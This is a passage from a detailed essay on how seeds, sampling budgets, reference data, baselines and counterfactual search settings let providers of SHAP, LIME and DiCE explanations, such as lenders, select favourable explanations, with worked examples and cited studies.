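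Conti and colleagues propose a measure that at least shows how much of a ranking to trust. They estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution over many runs and calculate how much the distributions overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top features whose distributions are sufficiently separate from one another. Somebody still has to decide how much separation is sufficient.

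Averages can hide the problem. Bansal and colleagues found that individual explanations from several image methods changed considerably with the methods' settings, but the average accuracy scores that researchers usually publish did not reflect this.

### Confident predictions and stable backgrounds

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (at least 90% or at most 10%) with uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the confident ones were less stable for several kinds of model. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that data set got into serious difficulty, so a confident prediction of low risk is often close to the average prediction. SHAP then has little to divide among the features, and when the gaps between their SHAP values are small, their order can easily change. Hwang and colleagues suggest small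 gaps as a possible reason for the lower stability but did not test this.

A provider can get steadier explanations by summarising the training data with K-Means, which groups similar records and represents each group by a typical one. The summary barely changes between seeds, so the explanations barely change either. But Shapley values depend on the background data, so using a summary of 100 typical records instead of the full data changes the quantity being estimated.

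Hwang and colleagues compared each kind of explanation with one based on the full training data. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 distance exceeded its threshold in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random rows. The comparison is harder to interpret for neural networks because the predictions that their attributions add up to sometimes differed between the sampled and full-data runs, by as much as 22 percentage points for FT-Transformer on this data set. K-Means leaves a provider less room to choose among seeds, but using it can change the explanation more than a new seed would.

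### What five runs offer a provider

The best-of-*K* formula shows how much choice these differences create. On Give Me Some Credit, a second run has a 42.9% chance of naming a different leading feature from the first. If each of four further runs independently had that chance, at least one would name a different feature with probability 1 − 0.571⁴, or 89%. Hwang and colleagues also report how often this really happened in five runs:

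| Data set | Pairs with different leading features | Calculated chance of a change in five runs | Measured share of people with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 16% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 22% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 89% | 67.7% |

The calculation overestimates every time because the chance varies between people. Some have two features nearly tied for first place, while others have a clear leader that stays first whatever the seed. A calculation from average figures therefore gives only an upper bound. By the same method, the 24–49% for the top three becomes at most 67–93% in five runs and 92–99.8% in ten.

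Even the measured shares overstate what a particular lender could do, because a change in the top feature helps the lender only if it would rather name the new one. But two-thirds of borrowers is a large share for only five runs, and a lender is free to do more runs.

### Why small budgets widen the choice

Suppose a provider can afford *B* evaluations for one applicant, and that a single evaluation estimates a feature's weight with standard deviation σ. If it spends everything on one run, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√*B*. If it does *K* short runs instead, each averages only *B*/*K* evaluations and has a standard deviation of σ√(*K*/*B*). The largest of *K* normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations above the mean, so the most favourable short run is off by about

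σ√(*K*/*B*) × √(2 ln *K*) = σ√(2*K* ln *K* / *B*)

Splitting the budget helps the provider both by giving it more runs to choose from and by making each run noisier. The square root of 2 ln *K* is somewhat too high for small *K*, so the table below uses the more exact factors of 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for a hundred. Its figures are for 10,000 evaluations, a true gender weight of 0.10 and σ = 0.5.

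| Number of runs | Evaluations per run | Standard deviation of each run | Expected lowest weight for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.050 | −0.03 |

If the lender does a hundred short runs, it can expect to find one in which gender appears to have helped the applicant slightly. The hundred runs together take no more compute than one accurate run.

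The square-root rule behind this is well supported for SHAP. Covert and Lee proved that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions for one version of Kernel SHAP, and their experiments showed the same pattern for the original version. The rule fails once a run covers every coalition, and the bell curve may be a poor approximation for very short runs.

Larger budgets reduced disagreement, though not always steadily. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons over the top-3 threshold fell from 49% to 19%. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on a set of film reviews and found that, with fewer than about 4,000 samples, slight changes in the number of samples produced very different explanations. Earlier analyses had used as few as 500 samples.

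Limited computing time can also be a legitimate reason for a small sampling budget. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that larger samples may be impractical where users need a quick answer. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to produce one set of explanations for the 9,000 test borrowers in Give Me Some Credit. But that is under ten seconds per borrower, so a bank that finds it impractical to run SHAP five times for everybody can easily run it fifty times for one applicant who might sue.

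### How unstable LIME is

LIME is usually less stable than SHAP. Conti and colleagues compared how many top features each method ranked reliably for a random forest. On mobile phone data, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 96% of cases, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP in 16%. On heart disease data, the figures were 74% and 36%.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIME with 1,000 artificial cases per run, asking for the five most important features. In 100 runs on a single breast cancer case, only three features appeared in every explanation. LIME was much less consistent on a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (24 hourly readings of 25 measurements). For two patients, two runs gave the same top input only 37% and 31% of the time. At those rates, a hospital that wanted a different top input could usually get one by running LIME once or twice more.

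Results for images are more mixed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the ranking of the ten most important regions. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between the rankings from two runs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found correlations from 0.43 to 0.98 on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, depending on how they divided the page. The lowest came from Quickshift, an algorithm that groups similar pixels, and the highest from a plain grid of sixteen rectangles. When they kept each block of text whole and divided the rest of the page more and more finely, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.62. A finer division leaves more weights to estimate, which makes each estimate less certain.

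### Better estimators

In paired sampling, SHAP evaluates each coalition of features it draws along with its complement, which contains all the other features. Covert and Lee found that this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average, and *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that it helps.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing each coalition with its complement reduces noise. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing keeps the even part from adding noise. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. On a health survey with 79 features and a budget of 5,864 evaluations, its mean squared error was about 60 times smaller than that of sampling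 random orders of features. If the error is mostly random, the standard deviation is nearly eight times smaller, and so is the gain from picking the best seed. OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven estimators in the comparison, though others beat it on some data sets.

These estimators take the background data as given, so they would not have helped on Give Me Some Credit, where Kernel SHAP already evaluated every coalition and the leading feature still changed in 42.9% of pairs. That case calls for a better choice of background rows. Baniecki and colleagues' method, compress then explain, selects rows that together resemble the full data. It often matched the accuracy of randomly chosen rows while using a half or a third as many. When Hwang and colleagues tried it, disagreement about the leading feature fell from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit but rose slightly on German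 Credit and Diabetes. Diabetes has only 313 training records, so the provider can use them all, and doing so brought disagreement to zero after rounding.

A provider can also keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. Picking the most favorable of a hundred such runs would typically shift an attribution by no more than 2.5% of that gap, which is enough to reorder features with nearly equal attributions but little else. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) offers a similar stopping rule for an estimator that updates its answer in rounds. Both rules apply to how coalitions are sampled, so a provider could satisfy them and still try different background rows.

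Zhou and colleagues use a statistical test to set LIME's sample size. Each time their method, S-LIME, picks the next most important feature, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up would hold in a new sample, and draws more artificial cases if not. With up to 100,000 cases per explanation, the top three features for the two sepsis patients were the same in every run. For one patient, the fifth feature still sometimes differed between runs, and no sample size can reliably rank features that are truly tied. Stadler and colleagues replace LIME's random draws with points chosen to be as informative as possible, which greatly reduces the number of predictions needed.

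The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers many more variants, with different ways of drawing samples or fitting the formula. A provider would have less to gain from trying different seeds if it committed to one of these variants in advance. Otherwise, it could run several variants, send the result it preferred, and cite a published paper to justify its choice.

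## Settings and reference data that change an attribution

With unlimited computing time, a lender would get practically the same SHAP values from every random seed. It could still choose among many explanations, because the quantity that the software estimates depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, how it defines a feature's absence, and whether it uses SHAP or LIME.

### The reference group in SHAP

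The effect of the reference group is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is a constant plus a weight times each feature. Filling in the applicant's income changes such a score by the same amount whichever other features are already in place, so the Shapley value of income is simply

*w* × (*x* − mean)

Here *w* is the weight on income, *x* is the applicant's income, and the mean is the average income of the reference group. Suppose *w* is 0.01 per €1,000 and the lender has refused the applicant, who earns €30,000.

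| Reference group | Mean income | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €35,000 | −0.05 |
| Accepted applicants | €50,000 | −0.20 |
| Refused applicants | €28,000 | +0.02 |

All three figures are exact and reproducible. SHAP values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference group's average score, so each row helps to explain a different gap. The lender can therefore truthfully tell her that her income counted heavily against her, or slightly in her favour, depending on which row it uses. The last row compares her with other people who also failed, which does little to explain why she failed, but the letter need not mention the comparison.

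Changing the reference group can also shift attribution from one feature to another. Bordt and colleagues built a toy data set with two population groups, which they suggest thinking of as men and women. They explained one prediction twice, comparing the person first with her own group and then with everybody. Almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other. In the extreme case where everyone in the reference group shares the person's gender, replacing their gender with hers doesn't change the model's output, so SHAP gives gender an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

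Proposals for using Shapley values in US refusal notices add options beyond the two comparison groups in the official commentary. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a single artificial applicant who stands at the 75th percentile on every predictor. For one refused applicant, the age of her credit history accounted for about 59% of the gap between her and this artificial applicant, and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead uses real applicants whose scores fall within a passing band, and considers two policies for picking them. It states that "neither choice follows from the Shapley allocation rule".

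That paper also groups related fields into six blocks, so exact computation takes only 64 evaluations per reference. But the Shapley value of a block generally differs from the sum of its fields' separate values, so the grouping is another choice that affects the attribution. Grouping also leaves the lender some freedom in what to write, because a bad result for the revolving credit block could reflect a high balance or a low limit.

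Researchers in other fields have chosen background data in nearly opposite ways, each for a sensible reason. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless traffic, so the attribution shows how a suspicious connection differs from normal ones. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses records that resemble the anomaly as closely as possible, to reflect its context. A lender could cite the first paper as a precedent for comparing an applicant with accepted applicants, and the second for comparing her with people much like herself.

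*VARSHAP* (2025) objects to any comparison with a whole population. In its experiment, SHAP's attributions for one point changed considerably when the data pattern changed only for a distant group. It calls this a flaw because nothing near the point had changed. That seems right if the reader wants to know how the model behaves around one applicant, but less so if the reader wants to know how that applicant compares with everybody else.

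The choice of reference data doesn't always matter. *RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training data and the full data made a negligible difference as long as the two had similar distributions. It also cites earlier work in which deliberately skewed background data substantially distorted SHAP explanations. The first finding therefore doesn't cover a choice between accepted and refused applicants, who differ systematically.

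### What it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP's usual rule for filling in absent features ignores the values of the features that are present. This can create impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old applicant with thirty years in the job. Conditional SHAP avoids this by filling in only values that fit the present features, but it is difficult to estimate which values fit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two rules are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. When features are perfectly correlated, the results can differ by an arbitrary factor.

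Suppose the linear model also receives the applicant's rent but gives it no weight, and that rent and income determine each other exactly in this data set. With all applicants as the reference data, the usual rule gives −0.05 to income and 0 to rent. The conditional rule uses the fact that each feature reveals the other, so whichever is added first accounts for the whole −0.05 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −0.025, even though the model ignores rent.

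A lender trying to hide discrimination would prefer different rules depending on whether its model uses gender directly. If the model gives no weight to gender but a lot to part-time work, which correlates with gender, the usual rule reports exactly zero for gender. A woman who suspects indirect discrimination would learn more from the conditional rule. If the model does use gender directly, the conditional rule may look better for the lender, because it can shift part of gender's effect onto part-time work. Sarpong and Commey recommend the usual rule as the default for models built from decision trees, and recommend discussing the conditional rule where the correlation is structural and meaningful.

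### Baselines in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, compares the input with a single baseline, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and measures how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. A feature's attribution is the output's average sensitivity to it multiplied by the feature's change from baseline to input.

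Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together. The output's sensitivity to each grows steadily from 0 to 1 and averages ½, so each feature gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), only *x*₂ changes, so *x*₁ gets 0 and *x*₂ gets 1. The output is 0 at both baselines, so the method divides the same total differently in the two cases.

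A black baseline gives zero attribution to every pixel that is black in the picture, even if the network recognised the object by its dark shape. Sarpong and Commey consider this baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They cite work by Sturmfels and co-workers in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline could give most features attributions of opposite sign.

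### Kernel width in LIME

LIME fits a straight line to the model's scores near the applicant, and the kernel width determines what counts as near. Suppose the score is *f*(*x*) = *x* − *x*³, where *x* is a feature's difference from the applicant's value. The score rises with *x* between −0.58 and 0.58 and falls outside that range.

Suppose the fit weights points by a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*. The slope of the best line is the weighted average of *x* × *f*(*x*) divided by the weighted average of *x*². For a bell curve, *x*² averages *s*² and *x*⁴ averages 3*s*⁴, so

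slope = (*s*² − 3*s*⁴) / *s*² = 1 − 3*s*²

The slope is 0.73 when *s* is 0.3 and −0.47 when *s* is 0.7, changing sign at 1/√3, or about 0.58. In LIME's explanation, a higher value helps the applicant at the narrower width and hurts her at the wider one. Drawing a million more artificial applicants would only make each estimate more precise. Neither slope is a mistake, since a small increase does help her and a large one does hurt.

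A LIME user doesn't set *s* directly. It depends on both the spread of the artificial applicants, which follow a bell curve, and the width of the kernel that weights them. If the applicants have a standard deviation of 1 and the kernel is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.71, *s* is 0.58. Bordt and colleagues mention research on principled ways to choose the kernel width, but they expect good defaults to exist only in certain cases.

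### Dividing up an image

For images, LIME's features are usually regions called superpixels, and the user chooses how many. Bansal and colleagues tested this and other settings in 2020 on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers. They scored explanations partly by insertion, which adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attributed importance and records how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. Changing the number of superpixels made LIME's insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed did.

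That ratio overstates the difference for a single picture, because Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over all the photographs before measuring how much they varied. A new seed raises the score for some pictures and lowers it for others, so averaging cancels most of its effect. If the seed effects were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about 42 (the square root of 1,735), and the ratio for one picture might be as low as 3. The number of superpixels would still matter more than the seed, but not overwhelmingly.

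Another method they tested slides a blank square across the picture and records how far the score falls. The resulting map was blank when the square was much smaller than the object, as with squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and ended up larger than the ball. A user who doesn't know the relevant object's size in advance has no obvious way to choose the size of the square.

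Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, found similar problems with classifiers that detect disease and damage in barley grains. Dividing the same photograph in two different ways gave different LIME explanations of the same model. They also describe choices made after the attributions are computed. Some methods produce a separate value for each colour channel, and averaging the three values gives a different map from taking their maximum. Scaling each map to its own largest value makes a faint explanation look as strong as a pronounced one. A provider can therefore change what the recipient sees without changing the underlying attributions.

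### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They generally raised the sample sizes until further samples barely changed the explanations, so the disagreements they found are mostly not sampling noise. One test used a neural network trained on seven features from criminal defendants' records. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.

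Disagreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same place for fewer than a tenth of the top eleven places. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they used the same superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which work pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on what the methods treat as a feature.

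More recent studies have found the same pattern. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranked the features of a credit-risk model by overall importance. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. In *XALIGN* (2026), which also used German credit data, SHAP and LIME broadly agreed on features such as loan duration and credit amount, but did not always agree on the direction or size of an effect.

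The choice of method also affects which of a language model's written explanations ranks best. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank explanations of a model's answers by how well they matched what had influenced the answer. The two methods ranked the same explanation first for only about a fifth of the 10,880 questions. Training a model to score better under one method did little to improve its score under the other.

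*GRANITE* (2026) draws on earlier work that traces such disagreements to two main causes. Methods differ in how they split an effect that depends on two features together, as in the *x*₁*x*₂ example, and in how they treat correlated features, as in the example of income and rent. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where these effects are small, so the methods agree more closely within each region.

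Sarpong and Commey warn against calling every difference between attributions a disagreement. They would first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and the same rule for absent features, and have little approximation error. By that standard, many published disagreements are comparisons of different quantities. An engineer who can see the settings can make these checks, but a rejected applicant can't, because the applicant sees only a list of reasons.

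Tests of which explanation is more faithful to the model can also conflict. One common test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks that the model's score stays about the same. Another removes those features and checks that the score falls. Suppose a good income or good savings is enough for a loan, and an applicant with both is accepted. An explanation that names only her income passes the first test but fails the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests, and a third based on small changes to the input, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A provider can therefore choose a test that favours the explanation it prefers.

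### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In about a third of their reasons, they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published. In 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and in 32% that one explanation matched their intuition better. Participants who gave this last reason were choosing by the result, as the bank analyst did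 with her background data.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, five described no way of settling them, and two proposed measuring the quality of the explanations. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups into a striking figure of 86%, but that is only twelve people.

### When a setting is defensible

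Having several valid explanations is not in itself a fault. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that a loan applicant needs a short list in which acting on any item would make a difference. A scientist studying proteins might prefer a longer list with some false leads, because she can weed those out and doesn't want to miss a discovery. Sarpong and Commey similarly call dependence on the baseline "the correct behavior" of a method, unless the user fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one.

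This reply works when the provider states the question first and derives the setting from it. If a refused applicant wants to know how she fell short, the provider can defend comparing her with people who passed, but not with other refused applicants. SHAP's usual rule for absent features is right for asking whether the model's formula uses gender, while the conditional rule suits asking whether gender is informative about the score through other features. A kernel width is defensible if it matches the size of change the applicant could realistically make, and the provider should tell her that size.

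The order matters because a provider can choose a question afterwards to fit its result, just as it can choose a ranking rule. A lender that tried all three comparison groups and then picked the refused applicants could say that it wanted to show what sets the applicant apart from them. The applicant has no say in which question the lender answers. Using the same setting for every applicant would stop the lender from tailoring the comparison to each case, but it could still pick the setting that serves it best on average.

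Even a clearly stated question leaves some settings open. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in a refusal notice. They found that the law and the purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. It is also hard to think of a question about an image of a diseased grain that would call for 50 superpixels rather than 60, so a provider can't defend that number by pointing to what the recipient wanted to know.

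Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist that covers the baseline, the rule for absent features, the grouping of features, the sample size and the seeds. With these details, another researcher could reproduce the attribution and see which comparison it is based on. But the checklist doesn't include the other settings the provider tried.

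## Starting points, stopping rules and budgets in counterfactual search

Once the provider has chosen its settings, more computing brings SHAP values closer to a fixed target. Counterfactual methods also have a target. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, describes it as the "closest possible world" in which the outcome would have been different. But most software stops long before it has searched enough to guarantee that it has found that world. If 14 features describe an applicant and each has ten possible values, there are 100 trillion combinations, and checking them all at a million per second would take about three years. The provider's settings determine which tiny share of them the software checks.

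### A search with two features

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of €30,000 and savings of €2,000. The model accepts anyone with an income of at least €42,000, anyone with savings of at least €9,000, and anyone with at least €33,000 in income and €4,000 in savings. The search software has no access to these rules, so it raises the applicant's figures in steps of €1,000, by up to €20,000 for income and €10,000 for savings, and runs the model on each version. It tries income alone first, then savings alone, then combinations, beginning with the smallest rise in income. There are 230 versions, and the software keeps the accepted version with the smallest total change so far.

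| Versions checked | Best answer so far | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 | €12,000 more income | €12,000 |
| 27 to 51 | €7,000 more savings | €7,000 |
| 52 or more | €3,000 more income and €2,000 more savings | €5,000 |

All three answers are true of the model. A lender whose software stops at the first success will send that answer. If the software tries savings before income, it first succeeds after seven checks, and the lender tells the applicant that she needs €7,000 more in savings.

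Even when a search covers all 230 versions, its result depends on the distance function. If the lender counts €1,000 of savings as equal to €5,000 of income, the combination is 13 units away and the rise in income alone is 12, so the search returns the rise in income alone. It returns the same result if the lender doesn't permit changes to savings.

Some methods start from a real applicant whom the model accepted, and restore as many of the refused applicant's own values as they can without losing the acceptance. If the refused applicant has €30,000 in income and €2,000 in savings, starting from someone with €45,000 in income and €3,000 in savings would give the answer that she needs €15,000 more income, while starting from someone with €31,000 in income and €12,000 in savings would give the answer that she needs €10,000 more in savings. Methods that improve a candidate in small steps can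 also reach very different answers from nearly the same starting point, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*.

### DiCE's random method

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced DiCE to show people a varied set of counterfactuals. Random search is the simplest of the several search methods the software now offers. As Hinns and colleagues describe it, the method replaces *n* randomly chosen features of the applicant with values from other people in the training data. It starts with *n* = 1, raises *n* until a swap flips the decision, and returns that swap. The random seed can determine whether the method tries a different gender or a higher income first.

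The code that the open-source project behind DiCE publishes, InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*, differs from this description in several ways:

1. It makes 1,000 copies of the applicant's record and draws a random value for every feature of every copy, by default from the range found in the training data.
2. In each copy, it replaces one randomly chosen feature with the drawn value, and runs the model on all the copies.
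3. It repeats this on the already altered copies, so that each now differs from the applicant in up to two features. It does this second round even if the first was successful.
4. If it still has fewer successes than the provider asked for, it continues for up to as many rounds as there are features that may change.
5. It pools the successes from all the rounds, removes duplicates and picks the requested number at random.
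6. Unless the provider turns this step off, it tries to move continuous features such as income back towards the applicant's own values.

The compulsory second round affects what the applicant reads. Suppose there are ten features and 5% of single changes flip the decision. The first round then yields about 50 successes. If changes don't interact, the second adds about 88 more, each with two changes, at least one of them unnecessary. So before the final clean-up, an applicant who needs only one change has just a 36% chance of getting a one-change answer. The clean-up can't undo an unnecessary change to a category, such as gender or type of job.

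InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, part of DiCE's documentation, shows that a single run can give a provider several explanations to choose from. For a 31-year-old married man who works 60 hours a week in sales, DiCE returns four ways to change the model's prediction of his income class. The first changes his race to White and cuts his hours to 31, the second cuts his hours to 11, the third changes only his race, and the fourth makes him single and 79 years old. The third shows that the cut in hours in the first was unnecessary. It also shows that changing race alone can change the prediction, which a provider that reported only the second or fourth would not reveal.

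Naming the method does not fully specify the search, because two versions of "DiCE random" could search different sets of candidates. On GitHub, a contributor called giandos200 proposed that each round replace *n* features at once instead of one, and described this as slower but more complete. Reporting the seed does not always make the result reproducible either. The generator that picks the features is seeded only when the published code draws a value for a continuous feature. If the provider allows only categorical features to change, two runs with the same seed setting can give different answers unless the provider seeds that generator separately.

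### Budgets in seconds and in evaluations

Most searches need a limit, which providers can state in seconds or in evaluations (the number of versions on which the software runs the model). Suppose the lender in the two-feature example allows five seconds. A computer that checks ten versions per second gets through 50 and recommends €7,000 more in savings. With the same code, settings and time limit, a computer twice as fast gets through 100 and finds the combination of income and savings. The faster computer may also give the slower one's answer if it is busy with other work. A limit of 50 evaluations avoids this problem because the search then stops at the same place on any computer.

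Hinns and colleagues therefore advise providers to express budgets in evaluations or iterations, and to name the hardware if they can't avoid a time limit. DiCE's random method already limits its search by count. With 14 features and the default settings, it checks at most 14,000 altered records before the clean-up.

Setting the search budget as a number of evaluations makes the result reproducible, but the provider can still choose that number after seeing the results. A lender that wants more deposits could watch the search, stop it after 40 evaluations, when the best answer so far is for the applicant to save more, and report 40 as the budget. An auditor who reruns the search with that budget will get the same answer.

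The lender can also automate this by adding a condition to the stopping rule, so that the software rejects any answer that changes gender and keeps searching. If one in twenty of the successful versions leaves gender alone, the software will discard 19 on average before it keeps one. The selection happens within one run with one seed, so the lender can truthfully say that it ran its software only once. Counting runs won't reveal the selection, so an auditor would need a record of the rejected answers.

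### Why a ban on sensitive features can improve the score

A simpler way to keep gender out of the explanation is to ban the software from changing it. The ban may not show in the quality of the results. Removing options can't improve the result of a complete search, but it may improve the result of a search that stops early, because each remaining option gets more tries. With 14 features, a first round of 1,000 copies gives each feature about 71 tries. If the provider bans changes to three of them, each of the others gets about 91.

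Hinns and colleagues tested this with DiCE's random method and a random forest trained on census records. They made 50 runs with different seeds for training the model and 50 with different seeds for the search, then repeated all 100 with a ban on changing sensitive features. Each run explained the same 500 test cases, and they recorded the average number of features that the explanations changed. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features than the unrestricted one, which gave it the better sparsity score.

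The ban made the score no better in the other 75 pairs, so it usually hurts the score. But an auditor who sees only the restricted run can't tell whether a poor score comes from a ban or an unlucky seed, and in a quarter of the pairs the score would have misled them because the restricted run scored better. Scores for a single applicant are even less informative, because averaging over 500 people shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 22. If the effects of the seed were independent across people and roughly normally distributed, a 25% chance that the restricted run has the better average would correspond to about a 49% chance that it scores better for one person.

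The result comes from one data set and a method that does little to keep explanations short, so the share could be quite different with other data or methods. Hinns and colleagues also found that changing the search seed moved the average more than changing the model seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports the opposite for neural networks trained on data from online courses. It used five model seeds and five explainer seeds, with counterfactuals for 100 students per course. The importance scores derived from the counterfactuals varied widely between models but much less between explainer seeds, and for two courses the explainer seed made almost no difference. A lender whose search method was this stable would gain little from trying new seeds, though it could still change the permitted edits.

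The ban also has a legitimate purpose, because telling a woman that she would have got the loan as a man doesn't help her decide what to do next. When Parmentier and Vidal (2021) tested their search method in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, they kept sex fixed and allowed age only to increase, wherever the data included them. A lender that wants to hide discrimination can cite this practice. The ban is reasonable in a search for advice but not in one for finding out whether the model uses sex, so the lender would need to run two searches to do both.

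### Disagreement between algorithms

DiCE is one of many counterfactual methods. *CEL* (2026), a software library for comparing them, contains 14. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals.

For the refused Australian credit applicant, Goethals and colleagues list the results of nine algorithms:

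| Algorithm | Features changed (of 14) | Changes sex? |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 1 | No |
| SEDC | 1 | No |
| CBR | 2 | No |
| NICE, four variants | 4, 5, 7 and 8 | No |
| WIT | 14 | Yes |
| GeCo | No answer found | |

Seven of the eight answers leave sex out, so a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning it could report almost any of them. Some of the differences between the answers come from the algorithms' goals and others from incomplete searches. CBR made the same change to the bank account as SEDC but also changed the time at the current residence, which SEDC's answer shows to be unnecessary. WIT and the basic variant of NICE both return the closest accepted person in the training data, but they picked different people, presumably because they measure distance differently.

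Goethals and colleagues cite a much larger comparison by Brughmans and co-workers, which used ten algorithms, 40 data sets and two kinds of model, with 200 cases for each combination of data set and model. For the average case, more than 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one algorithm's explanation, so a provider could avoid almost any single feature by switching algorithms. Getting a chosen feature into the explanation was harder, because only about 62% of features appeared in at least one explanation for random forests and 63% for neural networks. Averages for individual data sets ranged from around 20% to 100%.

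The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because most counterfactuals are short. A single algorithm that changes two of 14 features already leaves out 86% of them. The figure also covers only one feature at a time. A lender that wants to avoid sex, marital status and family relationship needs one explanation that leaves out all three, and the comparison did not measure how often that was available. The figure is still discouraging for recipients who suspect discrimination, because they usually have one particular feature in mind.

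A provider can switch search methods within a single product. Hinns and colleagues found that scores differed more between DiCE's search methods than between seeds of its random method. The provider therefore has a choice even among methods that involve no randomness.

### Exact solvers

If a solver can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, the starting point and the order of trial shouldn't matter, and the provider can no longer choose when to stop. Such proofs are feasible for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are common in credit scoring. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, such as an income of €42,000. The model's output doesn't change between neighbouring thresholds, so the solver has a finite number of regions to consider. It can skip any region that requires a set of changes whose distance from the original input already exceeds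 that of the best counterfactual found so far.

Parmentier and Vidal compared their exact solver, OCEAN, with feature tweaking, an approximate method, on forests of 100 trees. Feature tweaking's answers were on average 1.4 to 31.7 times as far from the applicant as the closest ones, depending on the data set. On two of the eight data sets, it found no answer. An applicant could therefore be told she needs a change many times larger than necessary. OCEAN took an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds per explanation, and feature tweaking took 3 to 29 seconds where it succeeded. On the most complex forests, OCEAN finished within two minutes, while two older exact methods were still running after five hours.

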